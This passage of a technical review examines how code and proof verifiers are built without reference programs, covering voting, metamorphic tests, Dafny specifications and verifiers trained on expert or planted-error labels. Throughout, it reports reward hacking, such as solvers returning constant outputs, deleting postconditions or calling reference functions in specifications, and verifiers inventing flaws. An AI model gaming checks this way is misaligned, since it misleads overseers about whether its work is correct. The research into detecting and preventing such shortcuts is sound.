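About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Both mistakes are oversights about unusual cases, and programs from both universities shared them, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation.

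Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that the experiment tested only whether the programs failed independently. The data are compatible with voting, since at most eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so a majority would have been right on all million tests. The experiment shows that multiplying failure rates together makes a vote look safer than it is. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that life-critical software must fail so rarely that no experiment could establish independence.

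Language models are wrong far more often than these students' programs, so the size of the effect may be different for them. Several samples from a single model are even less likely to be independent, because they share all of its training.

A stricter rule keeps an input only if all the programs give the same output. With five independent programs that are each wrong 30% of the time, this keeps 17% of inputs, and only 1.4% of the kept outputs are wrong. But the rule removes the most useful tests. If one of the five programs has the zero mistake, its output differs from the others on every all-negative list, so the rule discards all of those lists. The remaining tests have correct outputs but cannot catch the bug. If all five programs have the mistake, the rule keeps those lists with the wrong output, 0.

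Agreement can therefore cause both kinds of error. A simple vote can choose a wrong answer when many programs share a mistake, and requiring unanimity gives no answer where the programs differ. Researchers have mostly used agreement as an extra check on human-written reference programs, as He and colleagues did for their GRPO rewards. The check is worthwhile even for these programs, because for 6.6% of the 32,500 problems He and colleagues processed, every program they had collected as correct turned out to be wrong.

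### Rules about how outputs must change

A tester who does not know the right output may still know how it should change when the input changes. For example, if a program finds the largest sum in a list, reversing the list must not change the output, and doubling every number must double it. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. A metamorphic test runs the program on an input and on a changed version of it, then checks the two outputs against the rule. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces the method to a 1998 report and stresses how little effort it takes, since a single relation can check any number of automatically generated inputs.

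*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness. If the relation is true, a test based on it never rejects a correct program (a false negative), but it may accept many wrong ones (false positives).

The program with the zero mistake satisfies both of the relations above. It prints 0 for [−3, −1], for the reversed list and for the doubled list, and twice 0 is 0. On any list, it prints the larger of the right answer and 0, so its output stays the same when the list is reversed and doubles when the list is doubled. A program that always prints 0 also passes both checks on every list, so a solver trained on these two relations alone could earn full reward without reading the input.

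A different relation catches the mistake. Adding 1 to every number must raise the largest sum by at least 1, because the best run contains at least one number. For example, adding 1 turns [−3, −1] into [−2, 0]. A correct program prints −1 for the first list and 0 for the second, but the faulty program prints 0 for both, which violates the relation. For lists of integers, this relation exposes the mistake exactly when every number is negative, so the tester still needs to include such a list.

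Finding good relations takes expertise, and Zheng and colleagues report that researchers now use language models to propose them. These proposals can be plausible but false. For example, "removing a number never increases the largest contiguous sum" fails for [2, −5, 4, 1], where removing −5 raises the answer from 5 to 7. A reward based on this relation would penalize correct programs.

Relations that hold only approximately cause the same problem. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three language models using 36 relations, such as the rule that paraphrasing a text should not change the model's answer to a question about it. On average, 18% of the tests failed. They examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. In many of the others, altering the text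 had also changed its meaning. The researchers used the relations to test models, not to train them.

### Relations that can be proved

For some kinds of program, mathematics provides relations that are certain to hold. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) studies optimization models, which describe a planning problem so that a solver can find the cheapest or most profitable plan. A language model writes the optimization model from a description in words, and the resulting model may run without errors but still describe the wrong problem.

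Each number in a problem's description has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost. Under optimization theory, that role determines how the best result must respond when the number changes. More capacity cannot make the best plan worse, and in a pure cost problem, a plan with no requirements must cost nothing. Li and Hai describe a violation in which raising the budget from 200 to 401 worsens the result from 3,540 to 3,890. This proves that the optimization model is wrong, even though nobody knows the correct result.

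On 326 optimization models known to be correct, these tests raised no false alarms. An earlier method flagged 54.9% of the same models. It pushes a number to an extreme and reports an error if the result moves by less than 5%, but a correct model may barely react, for example if it had spare capacity to begin with. Li and Hai's tests caught 56.1% of the main types of planted error, which gives a J of 0.56. (They call their tests "sound" because the tests never reject a correct model. Barr and colleagues would call this completeness.)

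Li and Hai also proved that such tests cannot detect some errors. The tests miss an omitted constraint if it never affects the best plan in any tested variation. Tests that vary one number at a time also miss a unit error that scales a single number by a constant factor. Detecting that error requires swapping two items that should be interchangeable and comparing the results.

The guarantee also depends on knowing each number's role, which in practice a language model has to extract from the description. Li and Hai examined flagged models that had still produced the right result and traced only 23.2% of the flags to real defects. Most of the other flags came from extraction errors, and an additional consistency check removed most of those.

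They used their tests to audit finished models. The closest example of training they cite is VRPCoder, a system for planning delivery routes. It checks a generated program on valid routes and on routes that break exactly one rule, and uses the result as a training reward.

### Validators and checkers

A validator checks only the input. For the largest-sum task, it rejects an empty list and accepts [−3, −1], but it doesn't determine whether the correct answer for that list is 0 or −1. A mistake in the validator affects training indirectly. For example, if it wrongly requires at least one positive number, it removes every test that could catch a program that returns 0 when all the numbers are negative.

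A custom checker decides whether a program's output is acceptable without requiring an exact match to a stored answer. He et al. needed one for 25.4% of their problems. One problem was to divide two numbers with an error of at most 0.001. The TACO dataset compared outputs as text, so it rejected a correct program that printed a different number of decimal places. A checker that allows for the error avoids this false negative.

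Sometimes a checker makes the reference program unnecessary. In one problem, for example, the task is to find two different numbers in a given range, one of which divides the other. The checker only has to confirm that both numbers are in the range, that they differ and that the division leaves no remainder. It needs no stored answer, so it is sound and complete as long as it has no bugs.

A checker can stand in for a correct program when an answer is easy to confirm. The largest-sum task is harder because an answer is correct only if no run of consecutive numbers has a larger sum. A checker can easily confirm that some run adds up to the printed number. For [−3, −1], this check rejects 0, since the only possible sums are −3, −1 and −4, but it accepts both −4 and the correct answer, −1. To rule out a larger sum, the checker has to solve the original problem.

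The table applies these substitutes to four programs, each given the input [−3, −1]. The correct program prints −1, the program with the zero mistake prints 0, another always prints 0, and the last sums the list and prints −4. Three of the five voting programs have the zero mistake.

| Substitute | Correct | Zero mistake | Always prints 0 | Adds up whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
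| Majority of five programs | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Reversing or doubling the list | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Adding 1 to every number | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Output must be the sum of some run | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

With GRPO, reversing or doubling would have no effect on training here, because all four programs receive the same reward. Adding 1 would give an advantage of +1 to the correct program and the one that adds up the whole list, and −1 to the other two. The vote would be the most harmful, giving −1 to the correct program and +1 to the zero mistake. A relation that misses a bug can often be combined with another that catches it, but voting for a popular wrong answer trains the solver toward that answer.

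### Generated tests as rewards

Most systems that train on generated tests replace only part of the reference program's work. *Themis* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) uses language models to write validators and input generators, but runs known correct solutions to get the expected outputs. With the best model, it produced tests for 95% of problems, and these tests caught 93% of deliberately varied wrong programs. GRPO training with the tests improved scores on three coding benchmarks by an average of 3% to 5%. The gain comes from better inputs, since the expected outputs were as trustworthy as before.

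Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, went further and built a system that generates entire tests and estimates how far to trust them. A language model writes an input generator, a validator and, where needed, a custom checker. It also writes a solution, which must reproduce the sample outputs in the problem statement. The system then generates more tests and has a separate judge certify each one. The judge is the custom checker if there is one, then a correct solution if one is available, and otherwise an exact comparison of outputs. The certification ratio is:

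certification ratio = tests certified ÷ tests requested

Solvita keeps the tests only if the ratio reaches a set threshold. For problems with several valid answers, it also requires evidence from a custom checker. If the tests don't meet these requirements, it discards them and tries another type of solution, such as a brute-force one.

Trivial tests such as [5] can earn a perfect ratio, because the ratio does not depend on whether the tests catch bugs. Solvita therefore has a separate component that looks for inputs on which a candidate program fails.

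The certification ratio also serves as the reward for training a small network that chooses which type of solution to try for each kind of problem. The language model itself is not trained. When every test is certified, an outside judge's verdict raises or lowers the reward, so training still relies on an external source of correct answers. With GPT-5.4 as the language model, the full system solved 82.4% of CodeContests problems, compared with 40.0% for a single attempt. That gain also reflects planning, repairs and stored experience, so it does not show how much the certified tests contributed.

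### Training a model to write the oracle

Developers can train a model to write a substitute instead of choosing one by hand. *RESTOR* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this for web services at ByteDance. Engineers often have to test a new service without a specification, using one recorded request and its response. RESTOR reads this pair and writes assertions, which are short checks that future responses must pass.

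The training data came from three professional testers. They marked the fields that matter in each response and agreed on what values each field may take. For most fields, they supplied three valid replacement values and three invalid ones. In a subscription service, for example, a plan's starting time must be a non-negative number of seconds. The recorded value was 1750832254, a valid replacement was 1750832255, and an invalid one was −1.

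If the generated assertions fail on the original response, the reward is −1. Otherwise it combines a score for checking the right fields with a score for telling valid values from invalid ones:

score = a × share of invalid variants rejected − b × share of valid variants rejected

If the weights a and b are both 1, this score is J measured on the testers' examples. Suppose there is one valid variant and one invalid one. An assertion that the starting time equals 1750832254 rejects both, so it scores 0. An assertion that the field exists accepts both, so it also scores 0. An assertion that the value is at least zero accepts only the valid one, so it scores 1. The reward therefore discourages checks that are too strict or too loose.

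Zhou and colleagues trained a small ByteDance model with GRPO and tested it on 229 new recordings. After training, its F1 score for choosing which fields to check rose from 77.3% to 85.4%. F1 combines the share of checked fields that matter with the share of important fields that are checked. The model left 28 important fields unchecked, down from 122. The number of assertions that fully matched the testers' rules rose from 549 to 663, compared with 622 for DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. These results come from a single training run.

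After deployment, engineers accepted over 96% of the generated test cases, up from 74.1%. Acceptance shows that engineers found the tests useful, but it is weaker evidence that the tests catch bugs. On 48 less tidy cases from the company's testing platform, the experts considered only 60% of the fields that RESTOR checked to be important.

RESTOR doesn't need a correct version of the service, but it needs people who can recognize incorrect responses. Labeling the fields took about four days, and writing the rules and variants took about two weeks. The resulting assertions mostly check types, ranges and permitted values. A subscription that starts on the wrong day still has a non-negative starting time, so it would pass the assertion in the example. A comparable assertion for the largest-sum task would be that the output is a whole number, which both 0 and −1 satisfy.

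## Can a formal specification replace a correct program?

A formal specification for the largest-sum task can state that no run of numbers has a larger sum than the program's result, without giving the largest sum itself. A verification tool then tries to prove that the program satisfies this specification on every valid input, so nobody has to supply a reference program or an expected output.

A specification has two main parts. A precondition limits the inputs, and a postcondition says what must be true of the result. For the largest-sum task, the precondition is that the list contains at least one number. A first attempt at the postcondition might be:

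- the result is at least as large as every run's sum

For [−3, −1], the correct answer, −1, satisfies this postcondition, but so does the faulty 0. The program with the zero mistake satisfies it on every list, because its output is never below the right answer. The tool could therefore certify the faulty program. A second postcondition prevents this:

- the result equals the sum of some run

No run in [−3, −1] adds up to 0, so the faulty program now fails. The second postcondition alone would not be enough, since a program that returns the first number in the list satisfies it. Together, the two postconditions allow exactly one result for each list.

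If a formal specification replaces the correct program, the specification has to be trusted instead. It can be simpler than a program because it doesn't have to say how to find the answer, but writing one takes skill. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to specify 50 entry-level programs.

### How the tool checks a program

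Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verification tool. Verus and Nagini are similar tools for Rust and Python. Each tool turns a program and its specification into proof obligations, which are logical statements that must all be true for the program to be correct. It then passes them to an automated solver. For the largest-sum task, the obligations include that the program never reads past the end of the list, that its loop eventually stops and that both postconditions hold when it finishes.

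Because the tool cannot run the loop on lists of every length, it relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each one. One useful invariant is that the best sum so far equals the sum of some run among the numbers already read. A correct program can start with the first number, which is a run by itself, so the invariant holds before the first pass. The faulty program starts at zero before it has read anything, so the tool reports an unproved obligation at that point. Programmers call invariants and similar hints proof annotations.

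In Lean, which researchers use mainly for mathematics, a person or model writes the whole proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. The theorem statement serves as the specification.

If the verification tools have no bugs, any program they accept meets its specification on every input, which no test suite can guarantee. However, they often reject correct programs. A correct program with a missing invariant fails just as a wrong program does, and the automated solver sometimes fails to prove a true obligation.

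### Rewarding partly proved programs

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* describes a reward based on how many obligations a program meets. The system sorts the obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions of called functions, safety checks, loop invariants and termination. It then calculates:

obligation ratio = sum of (weight × share proved) ÷ sum of weights

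Suppose a largest-sum task has two postconditions and four safety checks, and the postcondition category has weight 1 while the safety category has weight 0.5. If a program has the zero mistake, one postcondition and all four safety checks are proved, so its ratio is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. A program gets 0.33 if only the safety checks are proved, and 0 if it does not compile.

Now suppose the solver's four attempts are one program with the zero mistake, two that prove only the safety checks and one that does not compile. A pass-or-fail reward gives all four 0, so the solver learns nothing. With the obligation ratio as the reward, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

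This reinforces the zero mistake, which is acceptable only because a complete proof receives a much higher reward. A fully proved program gets a bonus of 2, for a total reward of 3. If a fully proved program replaces one that proved only the safety checks, its advantage is +1.70 and the zero mistake's advantage drops to −0.28.

The solver could also cheat by deleting the second postcondition, which would let the faulty program pass. The system compares the submitted specification with the original, and it deducts 1 point and withholds the bonus if they differ. It deducts 3 points if the solver tells the tool to assume an obligation instead of proving it. The system also fixes the number of obligations in advance, so the solver cannot raise its ratio by adding trivial ones.

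The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs with specifications and proofs. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program and writes only the proof annotations. In code generation, it receives the specification and writes both the program and the annotations. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks with a complete proof.

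| Training signal | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Reward for obligations proved | 76.7 | 93.5 |

Partial credit adds 22.5 points on code generation but only 1.5 on annotation repair. The researchers attribute the larger gain to groups in which every attempt fails. That mechanism is real, but average difficulty does not explain why code generation benefited so much more, because the untrained model solved about two-thirds of the tasks in both settings.

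The method still uses some reference material. In annotation repair, the reward includes hidden checks taken from a reference proof. In code generation, the reward needs only the specification, but the method also uses a second model trained on annotation repair. Without this second model, the result was 88.7%.

A proof also covers only the program it verifies. In another experiment, the model had to fix a bug in a real software project and write a separate Nagini program that captured the required behavior. After training, it proved the Nagini program in 88.1% of held-out attempts, but its fix passed the project's tests in only 72.5%.

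### Training a model to write specifications

If specifications are scarce, a model could learn to write them. Yan and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to Dafny code. Their first reward depended on whether the output compiled and whether Dafny could prove that the code met the specification. The models learned to write specifications that were true but useless, such as the postcondition that 500 is at most 5,000.

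The researchers then added a "subset reward", which compares the new specification with a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dafny has to prove two implications:

- reference precondition ⇒ new precondition
- reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)

The first check requires the new specification to cover at least the same inputs as the reference. The second requires the new postcondition to be at least as strong as the reference's on the inputs the reference allows. Suppose the reference for the largest-sum task says only that the result is at least every run's sum. A new specification that adds "and equals some run's sum" passes both checks. If the stronger specification is the reference instead, the weaker one fails the second check, because 0 satisfies the weaker postcondition on [−3, −1] but not the stronger one. The model's specification must therefore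 be at least as strong as the reference, and it can be stronger.

The table shows results for 512 held-out programs.

| Model and reward | Specifications proved | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, proof only | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion, with subset reward | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion, proof only | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion, with subset reward | 85.9% | 55.3% |

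The subset reward lowers the proof rate but produces stronger specifications at both sizes. It must be combined with the proof check because a contradictory postcondition implies every statement and would pass the second comparison. Strength is also measured relative to the reference Claude wrote, and a weak reference is easy to match.

These specifications describe what the code does, which may not be what its author intended. Given the program with the zero mistake, a perfect model would write that the result is the larger of 0 and the largest sum, and Dafny would prove it. Catching the mistake requires a second specification, derived from the task description. Yan and colleagues propose deriving one specification from the description and another from the code, then proving that the two are equivalent. Their experiments cover only the derivation from code.

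### When the specifications are weak

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter solver on 618 programming problems that came with Dafny specifications. The reward was 1 for a proved program and 0.1 for one that only compiled. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%.

Part of this increase came from weak specifications. One problem's only postcondition was that the result must not be negative, so the solver returned 0. Another specification contained a reference program, a function that calculated the answer, and the solver called it. Tan found these examples by inspecting the outputs for five held-out problems, so the share of the increase that came from such shortcuts is unknown.

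Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks on difficulty, faithfulness to the task description, and whether the specification gave away the solution. Only 1,149 passed the filter. On these tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7% but fell to 9.7% by the end of training.

Filtering removed easy rewards and left fewer successes to learn from. If a solver succeeds on a task 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only about a 15% chance of containing at least one success (1 − 0.98⁸). At a success rate of 25%, about 90% of groups contain both successes and failures.

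In a further run, the solver could see Dafny's error messages and had up to four attempts at each task. After training, it produced proofs for 31.1% of the held-out tasks, up from 5.4%. This result is not directly comparable with the 9.7%, because the new solver had 30 billion parameters and a different reward. The error messages did little to help it repair programs, as 87 of a sample of 90 successful held-out runs succeeded on the first attempt.

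### Errors in formal mathematics

Mathematical proofs depend on trusted statements in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, in which Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as a division with no condition that rules out zero. In 398 cases, the checkers produced a formal certificate of a defect. Seven of the 13 versions are of the same benchmark, miniF2F, so the counts include duplicates and are not error rates.

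Some defects make a statement too easy to prove. A vacuous statement has assumptions that can never all be true, so any conclusion follows from them. For the largest-sum task, a precondition that the list is both empty and non-empty would let every program pass. The wrong number type can also change the problem. If the specification allowed only natural numbers, which in Lean start at zero, the list could not contain negative numbers, and the program with the zero mistake would be correct.

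Other defects make a statement impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 statements with certified defects, and neither model proved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model proved three and the other proved two. Training on unprovable statements wastes compute, while training on vacuous ones rewards a model for proofs that establish nothing.

Automated checkers miss many errors of meaning. They certified only five defects in the original version of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. *Ground False* reports a closer audit of 367 ProofNet statements, which combined Lean checks, a language-model judge and human review. It found that 104 were mathematically false and another 100 did not match the original problem, or 56% in total. In six other benchmarks, between 4.8% and 60.0% of statements were unfaithful. *Aligning Faithfulness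 for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a ProofNet problem whose formal statement covered the complex case but omitted the real one, so even a correct proof of the statement would leave half of the problem unsolved.

These mismatches add up when a model has to both formalize a problem and prove it. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* cites reported accuracies of 97% for formalizing and 69% for proving. If the two steps were independent, about 67% of problems would come out right, but the best combination reached only about 36%. The paper traces much of the shortfall to differences between the formal and informal statements.

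Proofs can expose some of these errors. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test for problems with only one correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. The first postcondition for the largest-sum task would fail this test, because both 0 and −1 satisfy it on [−3, −1]. The test flagged 1.8% of problems formalized by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. This is a lower bound on the error rate, because a wrong statement can also allow only one answer, or none. Wrong statements also affect systems that use a proof to check a model's most common answer.

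## How are verifiers trained when nothing can be run?

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which neither a test suite nor Lean can check directly. Factual text such as a biography has the same problem. To train verifiers for such work, researchers use expert judgment, errors they planted themselves, or another model as the oracle.

Suppose the task is to prove that a program finds the largest sum of any non-empty run of consecutive numbers in a list. In a sound proof, the best sum so far starts as the first number, which is a run by itself. In a flawed proof, it starts at zero, and zero is treated as the sum of a run even though the program has not read any numbers yet. Everything after that step, including the conclusion, can be identical in the two proofs, so the verifier has to find the bad step.

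### Expert scores as the oracle

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a proof verifier at DeepSeek. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs and refine them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
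- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists any issues it finds and gives a score. Its reward is:

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

The format score is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. If the expert graded a proof 0, the verifier gets a reward of 1 for grading it 0, 0.5 for grading it 0.5, and 0 for grading it 1.

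This reward doesn't depend on the list of issues. Suppose the verifier misses the false claim about zero, wrongly reports that the proof never shows that the loop stops, and gives a score of 0. It still earns full reward. A solver that uses this criticism to repair its proof will rewrite a correct step and leave the real flaw in place.

OpenAI had seen invented criticisms in CriticGPT, an earlier model trained with human feedback to point out bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, but the models also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

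### Grading the criticism

DeepSeek's remedy was a second model, called a meta-verifier. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the reported issues were real and justified the score. The researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict these grades, then added its grade to the verifier's reward:

reward = format × score agreement × meta-verifier's grade

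The table shows the effect on four analyses of a proof that the experts scored 0, assuming the meta-verifier grades the analyses correctly. GRPO advantages are in brackets.

| Verifier's analysis | Reward for the score alone | Reward with the meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the real flaw and gives 0 | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Invents a flaw and gives 0 | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Finds nothing and gives 1 (two analyses) | 0 (−1.00 each) | 0 (−0.58 each) |

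On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The same meta-verifier graded the analyses and supplied the reward, so part of the increase may reflect the verifier learning what that model accepts. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) uses the same kind of reward to train verifiers that judge images.

Rewarding only the verdict can also damage the verifier's reasoning. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) points out that even a random yes-or-no verdict is right half the time. Early in training, its verifiers sometimes earned rewards for repetitive or garbled reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict. Such reasoning then became more common, and in the cases the researchers inspected, training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps. They added a judge that withholds the reward when the text loops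 or breaks off abruptly. The judge checks only the writing, so a fluent but invented criticism would still pass.

### Labeling new proofs automatically

DeepSeek used the verifier's score as the reward for training a solver. As the solver improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed more time to label them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labeling:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
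2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports an issue several times, and a majority of these assessments must confirm the issue.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed issue, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

The method works because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and repeated attempts find more flaws. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 32 independent analyses have about a 97% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.9³²). But if the verifier cannot detect the flaw at all, the proof gets a 1, and the verifier learns to accept it in the next round of training.

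This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. People still wrote the scoring rules and carried out those checks, and both models had learned from expert scores in earlier rounds.

Experts also graded the solver's final contest proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The verifier was therefore good enough to help train a very strong solver, at least for contest mathematics.

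Yang and colleagues had existing models label the proofs and experts spot-check the labels. Three models gave five judgments of each proof, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five agreed. They grouped the proofs by problem source, prompting method and solver, had experts check a sample from each group, and discarded any group in which experts and models disagreed too often. Of 30 groups, 18 passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The checks took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labeling all 20,904 examples by hand.

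Requiring unanimity tends to remove the proofs that are hardest to judge, just as it removes informative test inputs when several programs vote. The researchers kept such proofs in their test set of 238, on which their 32-billion-parameter verifier improved from 72.5% to 82.4% accuracy.

### Requiring eight acceptances

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier for university mathematics, up to the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Experts wrote full analyses of about 2,000 proofs, separating fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. During training, a meta-verifier compared each of the verifier's responses with the expert's analysis. The meta-verifier matched human assessments 96.7% of the time. Its job is easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which has no expert analysis to consult, but this method requires an expert analysis of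 every proof used in training.

The researchers chose difficult proofs for the experts, most of which were wrong, and this pushed the verifier toward rejecting everything. To balance the data, they had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added about 1,200 repaired proofs that other strong models accepted. Finally, they ran the verifier eight times on each proof and accepted it only if all eight runs did.

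The table shows results on 94 held-out proofs. Each row adds one component to the row above, except the third, which replaces the second row's reward.

| Method | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.4% | 23.9% | 0.28 |
| Reward for the verdict | 32.7% | 34.5% | 0.33 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 27.9% | 33.9% | 0.38 |
| More expert annotations | 20.2% | 43.2% | 0.37 |
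| Repaired proofs | 23.0% | 18.6% | 0.58 |
| All eight runs must accept | 15.0% | 20.6% | 0.64 |

The eight-run rule reduced false positives by 8 points and increased false negatives by 2, which is at most one or two proofs on so small a test set. False negatives rose so little because the runs are far from independent. If each run had an independent 81.4% chance of accepting a valid proof, all eight would accept it only 19% of the time. In practice, the verifier usually repeats its verdict. This also limits the reduction in false positives, since the verifier accepted 15% of the invalid proofs in all eight runs.

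Adding repaired proofs did more for J than any other step. Without them, the extra expert annotations had mostly made the verifier stricter.

### Planting the errors

Expert labels are expensive, but a trainer can cheaply produce a proof that is known to be wrong by inserting a mistake into a correct one, for example by changing "starts as the first number" to "starts at zero". The trainer then knows what the error is and where it is. The method relies on mistakes being easier to insert than to find.

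One experiment used 2,000 proofs from the online collection ProofWiki. GPT-4.1 inserted subtle mistakes, and the experiment then used reinforcement learning to train o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI reasoning model, to state its confidence that a proof was correct. The reward was higher the closer this confidence was to the truth.

The trained o4-mini was tested on contest solutions that mathematicians had graded. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the total scores it assigned differed from the mathematicians' by an average of 5.91 points out of 42. This error was 46% smaller than before training, and smaller than that of o3, a larger OpenAI model. On solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which the training data did not include, o4-mini also improved but remained less accurate than o3.

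Training on the same data barely improved three weaker open models, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B, at grading contest solutions. Qwen3 30B's grading error on the USA olympiad fell by only 1.8%. Yet the three models' rewards on held-out planted errors rose by 10% to 23%, compared with 13% for o4-mini. They may have lacked the reasoning ability to apply what they had learned, but they also trained for only 55 steps on a different service, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

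In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors that should lower a proof's grade by a chosen number of points. Their system, TROJAN, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a correct solution, a marking scheme and a target grade. Claude inserts errors, then criticizes and revises the result until it judges that the errors match the grade. Experts graded 50 of these proofs on the usual scale of 0 to 7. Their grades matched the target exactly 67% of the time and were within one point 83% of the time, so the severity of an error can be uncertain even when its location is known.

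The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on the planted errors, using imitation rather than reinforcement learning. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the models were given a reference solution and marking scheme, agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.35 for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 0.36 to 0.47 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Without them, it rose from 0.06 to 0.07 for the smaller model and from −0.11 to 0.06 for the larger one. The models had learned to compare a proof with a correct one, but showed almost no ability to find flaws unaided, even though the test errors were also planted.

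### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice and correct planted errors in multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They then compared how often the models noticed planted errors and errors made by a model. On Sudoku, a Qwen2.5 model noticed 94% of planted errors but only 8% of those made by a copy of the same model trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, the corresponding rates for a Gemma model were 83% and 20%.

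A model probably makes a mistake when the wrong step looks right to it, whereas a planted mistake can fall anywhere. This explanation is more likely than unrealistic planted errors, because for multiplication the error generator could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. Even when the models noticed a natural error, they often repeated it in their correction.

These models were small, learned by imitation, and checked for the kind of mistakes they make themselves. A verifier that judges another model's work may not miss the same errors that model does, and the o4-mini result shows that training on planted errors can help somewhat with natural ones. But a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a verifier will catch natural ones.

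An alternative is to collect natural errors and label them automatically. For *LeanPRM* (2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues had Claude models write proofs with each step both in words and in Lean. The models never saw Lean's output, because they would have used it to fix their mistakes. The first step that fails in Lean and every step after it count as incorrect. Another model filters out failures caused only by the formal code. The verifier learns from the steps in words, so it does not need Lean after training.

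This produced 10,634 labeled proofs without human annotation. After GRPO training on them, a 4-billion-parameter verifier labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, up from 48.2%. The same training on PRM800K, a large set of human-labeled solution steps, gave 60.3%. The LeanPRM verifier beat the PRM800K one on three of four outside benchmarks.

The error labels are less reliable than the correct labels. Claude Opus 5 checked a sample and disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labeled correct, but it rated as sound 26 of 60 steps labeled as errors in the two most common categories. Many of these 26 were probably correct steps whose Lean version had failed.

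Natural errors also change as solvers improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak solver's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong solver's.

### Checking only the most doubtful claim

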